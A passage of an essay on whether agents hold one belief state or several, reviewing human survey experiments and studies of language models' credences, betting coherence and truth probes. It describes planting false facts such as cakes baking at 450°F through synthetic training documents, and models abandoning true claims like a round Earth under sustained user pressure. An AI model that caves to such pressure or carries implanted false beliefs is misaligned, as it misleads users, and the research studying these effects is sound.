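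A one-state theorist can accept all this, because a spread of credence over possible percentages is still one belief state. But on her view an ideally rational agent would work out the same best estimate from that spread each time, so she has to add that real people consult only part of it when they answer. A fragmentationist would also expect averaging to help, since two guesses from different belief states would draw on different information. The larger benefit after three weeks doesn't favour either side, because forgetting the first guess and changing belief states would both make the guesses less alike.

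As with the noisy credences about rain, a better test would be whether a person's average guess differs between home and the office. Vul and Pashler's result shows that one person's answers can vary without a second belief state, but because they didn't compare settings, it doesn't rule out that a second state is sometimes involved.

### Paying for accurate answers

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. When a survey in 1988 asked how unemployment had changed since 1980, over 80% of strong Republicans but only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved. The Democrats may have been wrong about the facts, or they may not have wanted to give Reagan any credit.

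When someone answers insincerely, she doesn't believe what she says. If her belief depends on context, she answers sincerely but would answer differently in another setting. Only the second kind of answer is evidence for fragmentation, and a survey taker who sees just the answers can't tell which kind he has.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried to measure how much of the difference between the parties is insincere. In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked people for facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt, and offered some of them $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In their main comparison, which covers 885 supporters of the two parties, 39.6% of answers given without payment were mistakes that suited the person's own party and 28.1% were mistakes that didn't, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the difference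 was 6.1 points.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people to say "don't know". Prior and colleagues report that paying for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by slightly more than half, and that paying for "don't know" as well cut it further.

The further cut is evidence about how confident people were. Suppose a correct answer earns $1. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.4 to the answer that suits her party and 0.3 to each of two others will give the party's answer. If "don't know" earns 50 cents, she will choose that instead, because her best guess is worth only 40 cents on average. Without that payment, she looks like someone who firmly disagrees with the other side. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often realise this, and that the gap between the parties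 may be "more illusory than real".

Many of the people Prior and colleagues surveyed were probably guessing, rather than withholding answers they knew until they were paid. In 2008, the researchers gave some people no money and only asked them to answer as accurately as they could. This request reduced the gap between mistakes that suited people's own party and mistakes that didn't from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as much as payment did. But the share of correct answers barely moved, from 33.2% to 33.5%. People mostly swapped one kind of mistake for the other, which suggests that they were still guessing but leaned less towards their own side when asked to be careful. Payment did raise the share of correct answers across the two surveys, from 32.3% to 36.5%, so a few people may have known the answer or been able to work it out.

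A one-state theorist who thought partisans were cheering for their side would have predicted that payment would narrow the gap, and so would a fragmentationist who thought people have one belief state for politics and another for money. On the fragmentationist's account, a Democrat might sincerely report high unemployment in an ordinary survey and also sincerely report a lower figure when a dollar depends on it. Because both explanations predict the same result, payment can't distinguish between them. The engineer's colleague had the same problem when he thought of charging her for inaccurate forecasts.

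When the questions in 2008 referred to President George W. Bush, payment and the request for accuracy seemed to work only about half as well, but that difference could easily have been chance. It would also fit either account, because mentioning the president might be more likely to bring up a political belief state, but it also gives people more reason to cheer.

### Do people mean the false claims they endorse?

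The clearest evidence of insincere answers comes from a question people could answer just by looking at two photographs. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks surveyed 1,388 Americans. They showed them unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Trump's inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked half of them which photograph had more people in it. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but about 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Some of those Trump voters probably recognised the photographs and answered to support Trump, not because they saw more people in his.

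Other false claims seem to be sincere. Adam Berinsky (2018) found little evidence that people who endorsed rumours, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim, were insincere. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair (2024) tried several ways of getting more honest answers about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and concluded that most Republicans who said the election was stolen believed it.

These results don't contradict the payment experiments. Few people have a settled view of the federal debt, so a small prize or a polite request can change their guess. Someone who has heard for months that an election was stolen has probably formed an opinion about it.

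Payment is also a poor test of sincerity when people distrust whoever marks the answers. Suppose a man is 80% sure that the election was stolen, but 90% sure that the researchers will mark "stolen" as wrong. If they offer him $1 for a correct answer, he expects to earn 90 cents by denying what he believes and 10 cents by saying it. If he answers for the money, he will look more accurate because payment led him to misreport his belief.

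Behaviour outside the survey avoids some of these problems. Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber, cited by Prior and colleagues, found that supporters of the winning party became more optimistic about the economy after an election and planned to spend more. Spending rose in areas where many of them lived. People don't usually buy things to influence a survey researcher, so some of this optimism was probably real. But these were expectations about the future, and people could be sincere about those while still giving answers about the past that favoured their party.

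### Belief, access or a reason for answering

All these experiments leave it unclear whether a person's answer changes because she believes something different, can bring different information to mind, or has a different reason for answering as she does. The tomb story could have changed what the Vezo believed about death, reminded them of what they already believed about ancestors, or made it seem polite to talk about Rapeto as an ancestor. Time pressure limits what students can remember, but it also encourages them to settle for a good enough answer. Money gives people a reason to search their memories harder as well as to be honest.

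Fragmentationists such as Elga and Rayo treat a change in access to information as fragmentation, as with Lucille's access to Gretl's name. Insincerity is therefore the most important possibility to rule out.

An experiment to tell whether conflicting answers come from one state or several would have to test the same people in more than one setting. Suppose that Dana, who supports the opposition, says at party meetings that the official unemployment rate is about 8%, but says at work that it is about 5%. We ask her several times in each place, so that we don't mistake random variation within one opinion for two opinions. We ask for the official figure, so that it doesn't matter whether she trusts it. Then we vary the conditions under which we ask.

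Sometimes we offer her money only after she has chosen an answer, then give her three seconds to change it, which is enough time to stop cheering but not to search her memory much. Other times we offer no money but remind her of something she already knows, such as a headline she read last month. In each place, we also look at a practical decision that she makes privately and that depends on the rate, such as whether to invest in a fund that pays out if next month's official figure is above 6%.

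| What differs between the meeting and work | Late offer of money | Reminder | Private decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her reason for answering | Her answers converge | Little effect | Same in both places |
| What she can bring to mind | Little effect | Her answers converge | Differs until we remind her |
| What she believes, even with the same information in mind | Little effect | Little effect | Differs even after we remind her |

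If Dana's answers fit the last row, she could still have either one credence that shifts or two standing belief states. We could test which by telling her at work that last month's figure contained an error and seeing whether her answer also changes at the next party meeting, as we did with Fiona and the sheet of glass.

The reminder is the weakest part of this design. It might lead Dana to consider two conflicting beliefs together and give one up, as Lewis did with his beliefs about Princeton. Her answers would then match, and we would wrongly conclude that she had only been forgetting something. So we should ask her again a few weeks later, without the reminder. If she is back to 8% at the meeting and 5% at work, the reminder didn't have a lasting effect on her answers. If she now says 5% in both places, she may have changed her mind because we asked.

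## Does one degree of belief predict what a language model says and does?

If we asked Dana about unemployment in sixteen different ways, she would remember her earlier answers and try to make the later ones agree with them. Researchers can ask a language model each version in a separate conversation, where its other answers aren't available to influence it. Peter Hase and colleagues made an early attempt to measure models' beliefs in 2021. Newer experiments come closer to testing the one-state view, because they infer a single credence from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the rest.

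### Sixteen questions about one patient

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the machine learning researcher Bryan Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, it read a description of an experiment and considered which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

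Smolin and Wilder collected sixteen answers for each case. Three were about probability: a number between 0 and 1, a choice from five ranges, and a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. The second said that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise, the same odds the engineer refused. An agent that maximises its expected score should answer yes to all three if its credence is above one third and no if it is below. The other three sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

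### From one credence to sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model has one credence, z, in each case, and treated it as a latent variable. They then needed an equation linking z to the answers. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so the logit of 0.6 is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. For each yes-or-no question, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

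The log odds that the model says yes rise linearly with the log odds of its credence. Each question has its own α and β, which together determine the tipping point, the credence at which yes and no are equally likely. β also determines how sharply the model switches from no to yes around that point. The equation for the number the model states is simpler, with the number varying randomly around z.

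Suppose a model's tipping point for the 2-to-1 bet is a credence of one third, or odds of 0.5. At a credence of 0.6, the odds are 1.5, three times as high. If β is 1, the odds of the model accepting the bet are 3 to 1, so it accepts 75% of the time. If β is 4, they are 3⁴ = 81 to 1, so it accepts 99% of the time. At a credence of 0.25, the same two models accept 40% and 16% of the time. The model with the higher β behaves almost as if it applied a fixed rule, while the other is only somewhat more likely to bet when it is more confident.

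The equation's simplicity matters because if any relationship between z and the answers were allowed, one number could encode every possible pattern of answers. The hypothesis would then fit any behavior, as fragmentation does if it allows a new belief state for every situation. Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so a model that became less willing to screen patients as the patients became more likely to be ill would fit badly.

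### How well one number predicts the rest

They estimated each α and β from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions and predicting the probability answers.

One measure of success was concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly rank two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same question. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The other measure was R², the share of the variation in a model's answers that the predictions account for, which was between 60% and 90% for these models. Less capable models did much worse on both measures.

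Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, similar to the one needed in the engineer's case, that used the same α and β for every version of a decision. They estimated α and β from two of the three wordings and predicted answers to the third, then did the same with the three domains. Predictions for the strongest models stayed accurate, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but those for weaker models got considerably worse.

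They also tried giving each case two latent numbers instead of one. If a model had one credence for stating probabilities and an unrelated one for making decisions, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference for any of the nine models in any domain.

This is evidence against separate belief states for words and actions, but it doesn't rule out two states that always move together. For example, the odds a model bets by might always be 4.5 times lower than the odds it states. When it said 60%, it would bet as if the probability were 25%, like the engineer if she had two belief states. A single latent number would still predict its bets perfectly, because changing α in the equation would account for the difference. But the model would start accepting the 2-to-1 bet only when its stated probability passed 69%, instead of 33%, so its tipping point would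 reveal the difference.

Smolin and Wilder compared the tipping points with the thresholds in the prompts. In weaker models, the tipping point depended on the wording even when the three versions had identical payoffs, and it was often higher for bets. The higher tipping point could reflect a second, more pessimistic belief state for betting, but it could equally reflect risk aversion, as they point out. In the strongest models, these effects largely disappeared, so neither explanation is needed.

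For the best models, the probability stated in answer to a single question achieved over 90% of the predictive success above guessing that all the other answers achieved together. For example, guessing gives a concordance of 0.50, so if all the other answers together gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The stated probability was a much poorer summary for weak models.

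### Half the variation came from the reasoning

Sampling affects a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain. They had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then returned to the end of each piece five times to ask for a probability, which gave 25 answers per case.

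About half of the variation among the answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning they followed, and the rest arose after the reasoning. So asking again after the same reasoning is less informative than starting afresh, much as people's second guesses help less while they still remember the first. If a single answer has a variance of 1, averaging five answers that follow the same reasoning reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, compared with 0.2 if each answer follows different reasoning.

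In a second version of the experiment, the models answered all sixteen questions after each of twenty pieces of reasoning. The answers predicted one another better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. But answers from one line of reasoning still predicted answers from another better than chance. Instances of a model therefore seem to start with similar opinions and then diverge as they reason, so it can be misleading to attribute one credence to the model as a whole.

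### What decisions reveal that stated probabilities leave out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for detecting when a model has more information than it reports. The test requires no assumptions about the model's preferences.

Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of heart disease. In separate conversations, it diagnoses 50 of them as ill and the other 50 as healthy. If the model has no information about the patients beyond that 30%, the diagnoses must differ for reasons unrelated to who is ill, such as random sampling of the model's output, and about 30% of each group should have the disease. If 45% of the first group and 15% of the second have it, the diagnoses contain information about the patients that the stated probability left out.

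They ran this test on GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with four kinds of diagnosis. In all sixteen combinations, the decision added some information to the stated probability. To measure how much, they predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Including the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5 or 6% for the others, though in two cases the average was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

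A model with one credence for each patient can still make decisions that contain more information than the numbers it states, because it may round those numbers. For example, its credence might be 0.28 for one patient and 0.32 for another, and it might say 0.3 for both but diagnose only the second as ill. The extra information in these models' decisions therefore doesn't by itself show that they hold back a second opinion. Because a single answer may be rounded, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from many answers. When they applied a version of the independence test to z, the strongest models showed only small violations.

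Yamin and colleagues' second test checks whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly passed, six had results compatible with passing, and one, Llama diagnosing fevers, failed. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that passes both tests behaves indistinguishably from some nearly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities.

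That agent may not be the real one. A doctor who always reported half her credence would pass both tests, because her reports would still contain all the information in her credences and she would still be more likely to treat someone when she reported a higher number. An observer would conclude that she was unusually keen to treat people at low risk. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

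### Betting against one's own forecast

Earlier models show the clearest conflict between what a model says and what it chooses. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast events such as whether an AI company would reach a certain revenue. In a separate conversation, they showed each model the odds from a forecasting website and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the website's odds are 50% should bet that it will happen.

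No model bet in line with its forecast more than 79% of the time, and several, including the GPT models, often bet against their forecasts more than half the time. The models did understand the task, since all except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin and the market price was wrong.

Even if seeing the market's odds changed the models' forecasts, that is unlikely to explain why they bet on the wrong side. A model that moves part of the way from 70% towards the market's 50% should make a smaller bet on the same side. Reasoning through the question again could also change the forecast by chance, particularly if the first forecast was near the market price. But chance would put at most about half the bets on the wrong side, so there must be a systematic cause when a model bets on the wrong side more than half the time.

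The models' bets were also consistent with one another, mostly staying on the same side when Pal and colleagues changed how much the models were supposed to value extra money. A fragmentationist might see two stable belief states here, one for forecasting and another for betting. One could check this by reading the model's own estimate, which the prompt told it to form before betting. If the estimate agreed with the bet, the model's credence would differ between the two conversations, but if it agreed with the earlier forecast, the model would have kept the same credence and failed to act on it.

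In another experiment, Pal and colleagues let the models answer trivia questions or use a search tool if they were unsure. The models searched somewhat more often when they had expressed low confidence, but for some models the two were almost unrelated. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that gave informative estimates of their own confidence but kept answering when the penalty for a mistake made it better to abstain. A trained habit of answering would explain this without requiring the models to have a second belief.

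Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, raises a different doubt about stated confidence. If stated confidence mainly reflects how committed a model is to its answer, it could predict the model's later choices very well without estimating how likely that answer is to be true, so high predictability alone doesn't show that z is a credence.

Pal and colleagues found that how consistent a model appeared depended on how they measured its confidence. They take seriously the possibility that none of the measures captures the belief a model acts on, and also the possibility that the model has no fixed confidence. A model is well calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but good calibration was only weakly related to whether a model acted on its stated confidence.

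Smolin and Wilder tested mostly newer models on different problems and asked a different question, so these results don't directly contradict theirs. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet given the forecast, so a model that bet only at better odds than its forecast required would look inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder would have estimated a higher tipping point for that model and predicted its bets accurately.

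### Dutch books against language models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested whether the forecasts of fifteen models would lead to guaranteed losses, like the one on the two bets about rain. They gave the models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of fourteen events on the next day, such as a small rise or a large fall. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against those probabilities.

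In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. The first two add up to 0.7833. The bookmaker can split a dollar into three equal stakes, so that each bet pays a third of a dollar if it wins. He buys the bets on the fall and the rise from the model for about 26.1 cents and sells it the bet on either for 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel out whatever the stock does, so he keeps 1.1 cents.

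By this measure, the agent with two opinions about rain loses 10 cents per dollar, since her earlier loss of 20 cents came from two one-dollar bets. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost an average of 0.21 cents, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost 19.94 cents. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, so random sampling explains little of its loss. This pattern fits a single incoherent state better than a coherent one with noisy answers, to use two of the explanations for the two opinions about rain. Assuming a separate coherent state for each of the fourteen questions would only redescribe the incoherence, as it would have for the questions about rain and dry weather. A simpler explanation is that the model computes each answer separately,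 using approximations that don't quite agree.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that probabilities from separate conversations often broke the rules, while those that stronger models gave within one conversation were mostly coherent. This resembles Lewis putting his beliefs about Princeton together, but it doesn't show that the models had a coherent view all along, because a model that has already written 0.40 and 0.38 can add them up.

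Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The model's guaranteed loss rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and rose more when the person expressed optimism about the stock or offered a gut feeling of 70%. Some remarks increased the loss about tenfold.

How incoherent a model looks also depends on how researchers obtain its probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether various labels applied to a text and, separately, whether they didn't. When they took the model's probability of beginning its answer with "yes", the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. When they asked the model to state its probability, the average difference was 0.122. Li and colleagues say that a language model has no single probability for an answer. On that view, researchers who report a model's credence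 have to specify how they measured it.

### Updating by the wrong rule and getting a better answer

A model can also respond incoherently to new evidence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models' updates differ from those that Bayes' theorem requires, given the models' own probabilities. Some ways of presenting evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates. With others, the models seemed to use a rule of thumb learned in training, which often gave better results on the task than exact calculation.

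The barometer example shows how that could happen. Suppose a model starts with the same numbers as the agent at the office, so a falling barometer should raise its credence in rain from 0.7 to 0.82, but it gives 0.75. This violates Bayes' theorem. If the barometer is really only 1.3 times as likely to fall before a wet day as before a dry one, though, 0.75 is the right answer, and the model's mistake was to treat a fall as twice as likely. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places.

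Such a model has information about barometers that guides its forecasts but not its answers to direct questions about barometers. An access table records this kind of difference, as with Lucille and Gretl's name. The problem may be smaller in larger models, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that their updates fit the theorem better.

### Why a predictable model can still lose money

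Both findings can be true of the same model because they measure different things. R² compares the errors in a prediction with how much the answers vary from case to case. Suppose a model's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25 across many patients, and a prediction based on its other answers is typically wrong by 0.03. Then R² is 1 − 0.03²/0.25², or almost 99%. But the bookmaker made his 1.1 cents from a discrepancy of about 0.03.

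A steady bias can do even more damage without making a model less predictable. If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation are each always 0.05 too high, they add up to 1.1. The bookmaker makes 5 cents on every dollar, and anyone who knows about the bias can predict the model's answers exactly. Smolin and Wilder asked for a numerical probability only once per case, so they had no second number to compare it with. Yamin and colleagues checked some models for both kinds of consistency and found that models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well didn't necessarily obey the rules of probability.

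An interpretationist therefore has good reason to say that the strongest models have credences on these problems. A loss of a fifth of a cent per dollar is the kind of small discrepancy Ramsey expected when he measured people's beliefs, and it hardly affects what we would predict. The case is weaker for a model that loses 20 cents per dollar, or whose willingness to bet barely follows its forecasts. Schwitzgebel could describe some of these weaker models as in-between cases, though we would learn more from their values of α and β than from that label.

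A representationalist should be more cautious, because Smolin and Wilder calculated z from a model's answers and don't claim to have found it inside the model. It could be a quantity that the model stores and uses, or just a convenient summary of sixteen separate calculations whose results mostly agree.

These results weaken the case for fragmentationism somewhat, because a second credence for decisions would explain nothing more about the strongest models in these three domains. But Smolin and Wilder varied the question much more than the circumstances. The models didn't have to take on different personas or answer in different languages, and each problem was a single decision about something with only two possible answers. The models also had little reason to mislead anyone. Even in Werewolf, the model saw the game from the perspective of a player who wasn't a werewolf, and it was told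 that the prompt might be a request for analysis rather than a move.

To give fragmentation a fairer test, we could ask all sixteen questions about a patient in two settings, once for a hospital auditor and once for the patient's frightened husband, with the same medical facts. Suppose the model states a 30% chance of disease to the auditor and 10% to the husband. If it also advises him against screening at a threshold of 20%, and its other answers to him fit 10%, a second credence would predict its behaviour with him. If it tells him 10% but still recommends screening at that threshold, the lower figure is probably just tactful.

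## Do language models hold a belief beneath their answers?

Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's decisions from a single number, but they didn't test how the model responds to disagreement. If a model recommends screening a patient and drops the recommendation as soon as her husband objects, we might doubt that it ever believed she was at risk. We expect a belief to survive some pushback, to affect tasks that don't mention it, and to change when the evidence does. Researchers have tested models for all three, and some have looked inside them for a state that might be the belief.

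### Baking cakes at 450°F

Planting a false fact in a model is a good way to study how far a belief spreads. If a model says that cakes bake at 350°F and sets an oven to 350°F, it could be copying both from the thousands of recipes it was trained on. If researchers train it to say 450°F and it then sets the oven to 450°F, it probably chose that setting because of what it learned about cakes.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, including this one, usually in the model Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they had another model write articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact was true, then trained a copy of Llama on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the fact in the most convincing prompt they could find, and using a technique that overwrites individual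 facts in a model's weights.

Some of their tests depended on the false fact without mentioning it, such as requests for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models given the false fact through training or a prompt mostly answered as if cakes baked at 450°F. Directly overwriting the weights worked poorly, and often changed a model's answers about one consequence of the fact but not the others.

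The trained and prompted models differed more when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned it, but the trained ones mostly defended it, citing details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning also did little to make the trained models reject the false fact. One trained model, Qwen3-32B, wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

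An interpretationist would have good reason to say that the trained model believes cakes bake at 450°F. The prompted model is more like the listener who played along about the gold tooth, since it used the claim for the task but abandoned it when questioned.

Absurd facts were harder to plant. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It used the cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it.

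A fragmentationist could give this model an access table with one row for solving problems and another for checking texts. A one-state theorist might reply that being asked to find mistakes is evidence that the text contains some. We could test this by asking the model to find mistakes in a text that states the correct square law. If the model was only reacting to the request, it should reject the square law as readily as it rejected the cube law. If it accepts the square law when checking texts but keeps using the cube law to solve problems, it has different information available for the two tasks.

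### A false fact in the prompt

Training a separate copy of a model for each false fact takes a lot of work. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact that appeared in a marked space in its prompt. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the space before each document. They then tested it on new false facts, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas.

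A response counted as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The original model did this for 9% of simple questions. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt, as a person might when asked to assume something. Training on 100 facts raised the figure to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

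These beliefs were weaker under pushback than those of models trained on a single fact. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The model kept its answer more often than the original model did, but less often than a model trained on that fact alone. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. It then scored higher on several tests, but they point out that the reward could have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt without making it believe the fact more strongly.

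The researchers chose training settings that left the model's answers unchanged when the space was empty. The same model therefore acts as if Canada's capital is in the Himalayas in one conversation and answers normally in the next. This looks like an access table to which researchers can add rows at will. But each conversation could also contain a single belief state, since the two instances are given different text.

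We would have to look within one conversation to find two belief states at once. Suppose the model plans a tourist's trip to Canada's capital around mountain weather, but sends a letter for the Canadian parliament to Ottawa. Then both the false location of the capital and the true one are guiding what it does.

### Twenty turns of pressure

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used claims that hardly anyone doubts. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, and they expect someone who holds one to keep it even when she can't answer an argument against it. A person can be certain of what she had for breakfast, but that isn't a core belief, because not much else depends on it.

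The researchers chose five true claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. In each conversation, a user pressured the model for 20 turns with personal appeals and general sceptical arguments, but gave no evidence against the claim. The model was counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or stopped taking a side, but not if it only admitted that it wasn't certain.

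Every model backed down in at least one case. The newer models were better at resisting personal appeals, but they still backed down when faced with general doubts about whether a model can know anything. They granted that their confidence was only a product of training, then treated this as a reason to withdraw the specific claim. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models didn't treat these five claims as core beliefs under the conditions tested.

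Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of the five runs. A model that gave way 10% of the time would have a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five runs (1 − 0.9⁵), so the result shows that models can give way on these claims, but not how often they do. They also didn't test less important facts, so we can't tell whether the models give way less often on 2 + 2 = 4 than on the name of a minor river.

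Sokol and colleagues didn't test people. Someone might agree that the Earth is flat to end a conversation and still book a flight round the world. The researchers excluded replies that were openly hypothetical or accommodating, but they acknowledge that a model could go along with a user without saying so, and that they recorded only what the models said.

After GPT-4o conceded that the Earth is flat, it described ships fading into the distance without dipping below the horizon, and a sun circling overhead like a lamp. These answers are consistent with each other, as a fragmentationist would expect if the conversation had produced a new belief state, but a novelist could also write consistent answers without believing them. Asking the model to plan the shortest sea route from Chile to New Zealand in the same conversation would be more informative. If it planned a route that was short only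 on a globe, it would still be using its knowledge that the Earth is round.

### How much evidence an answer is worth

Two people can give the same answer but differ in how readily they would change it. Suppose Amy has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and Bea has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. If every possible bias of the coin seemed equally likely to them beforehand, then after k heads in n tosses their credence that the next toss will be heads should be

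p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Amy's credence is 2/4 and Bea's is 21/42, so both are 0.5. After one more head, Amy's should rise to 3/5, or 0.6, but Bea's should rise only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth the weight. They gave nine models evidence about a coin, sometimes as a list of tosses and sometimes as the total numbers of heads and tails. They then added new tosses, usually 16, and measured the weight as

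w = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final answer depends on the old evidence, and S is how strongly it depends on the new tosses. If raising the share of heads in the old evidence by 10 percentage points raises the final answer by 8 points, and the same change in 16 new tosses raises it by 2, the weight is 16 × 8/2 = 64. This is the correct weight for someone who had already seen 64 tosses.

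The nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when they saw them as a list, and of between 9 and 151 when they saw only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a list and its totals had led to the same estimate, five of the six models that Li and colleagues studied most closely gave different estimates for the two after the same 16 new tosses were added to each.

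A one-state theorist can allow for weight, since a complete set of credences covers both how biased the coin might be and how it will land next. But she would expect a list of tosses and its totals to have the same weight, because they contain the same evidence about the coin. When the models wrote out the totals first as part of their reasoning, 64 tosses had the weight of between 58 and 67, whether they were given as a list or as totals. The models' answers followed the written totals even when the totals were wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and must reread the text to recover its weight.

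The form of the evidence also affected which questions the models could use it for. When the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses rose by 10 percentage points, the probability of heads that Llama 3.1 8B predicted for the next item in the list rose by about 7 points. Stating a different rate of heads in words hardly changed that probability. But when Li and colleagues asked the three smallest models how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, the answers followed a stated rate much more closely than they followed the share of heads in a list.

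Like Lucille with Gretl's name, the models had the information but could use it for only one of the questions. When Qwen3-8B counted the heads in writing, it could use the list for the other question too. Elga and Rayo similarly described Watson's thinking as making information available on more rows of his access table. The larger models used the list for both questions more successfully, so the division may partly reflect how little a small model can work out without writing it down.

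### Reading truth from inside a model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. At each stage of its computation, called a layer, the model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model many sentences they know to be true or false, record the numbers from one layer, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then judges new sentences from their numbers alone. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes what she is thinking about.

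Suppose a layer had only two numbers, x and y, and the classifier learned to compute a score of 2x − y. It converts the score into a probability that the sentence is true:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If "Paris is in France" produces x = 3 and y = 1, the score is 5 and the probability is 0.99. If "Paris is in Spain" produces x = 0 and y = 2, the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12. On a graph of x and y, the direction in which the score rises fastest is the model's supposed truth direction. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but many probes work the same way.

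A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones may learn some difference other than truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell's probes judged common facts with over 80% accuracy, but their training sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included some negated sentences. Burns and colleagues had suggested in 2022 looking for a direction in the model's activations along which a claim and its negation have opposite values. But many properties other than truth also fit this description, such as being what most Westerners believe.

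More recent probes give better evidence, but their results still need careful interpretation. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general knowledge questions unrelated to the facts they had planted. It usually classed a planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, unless the falsehood was absurd. But it gave much the same results for falsehoods in the prompt, which the models often abandoned when challenged. So a probe can class a claim as true even when the model won't defend it.

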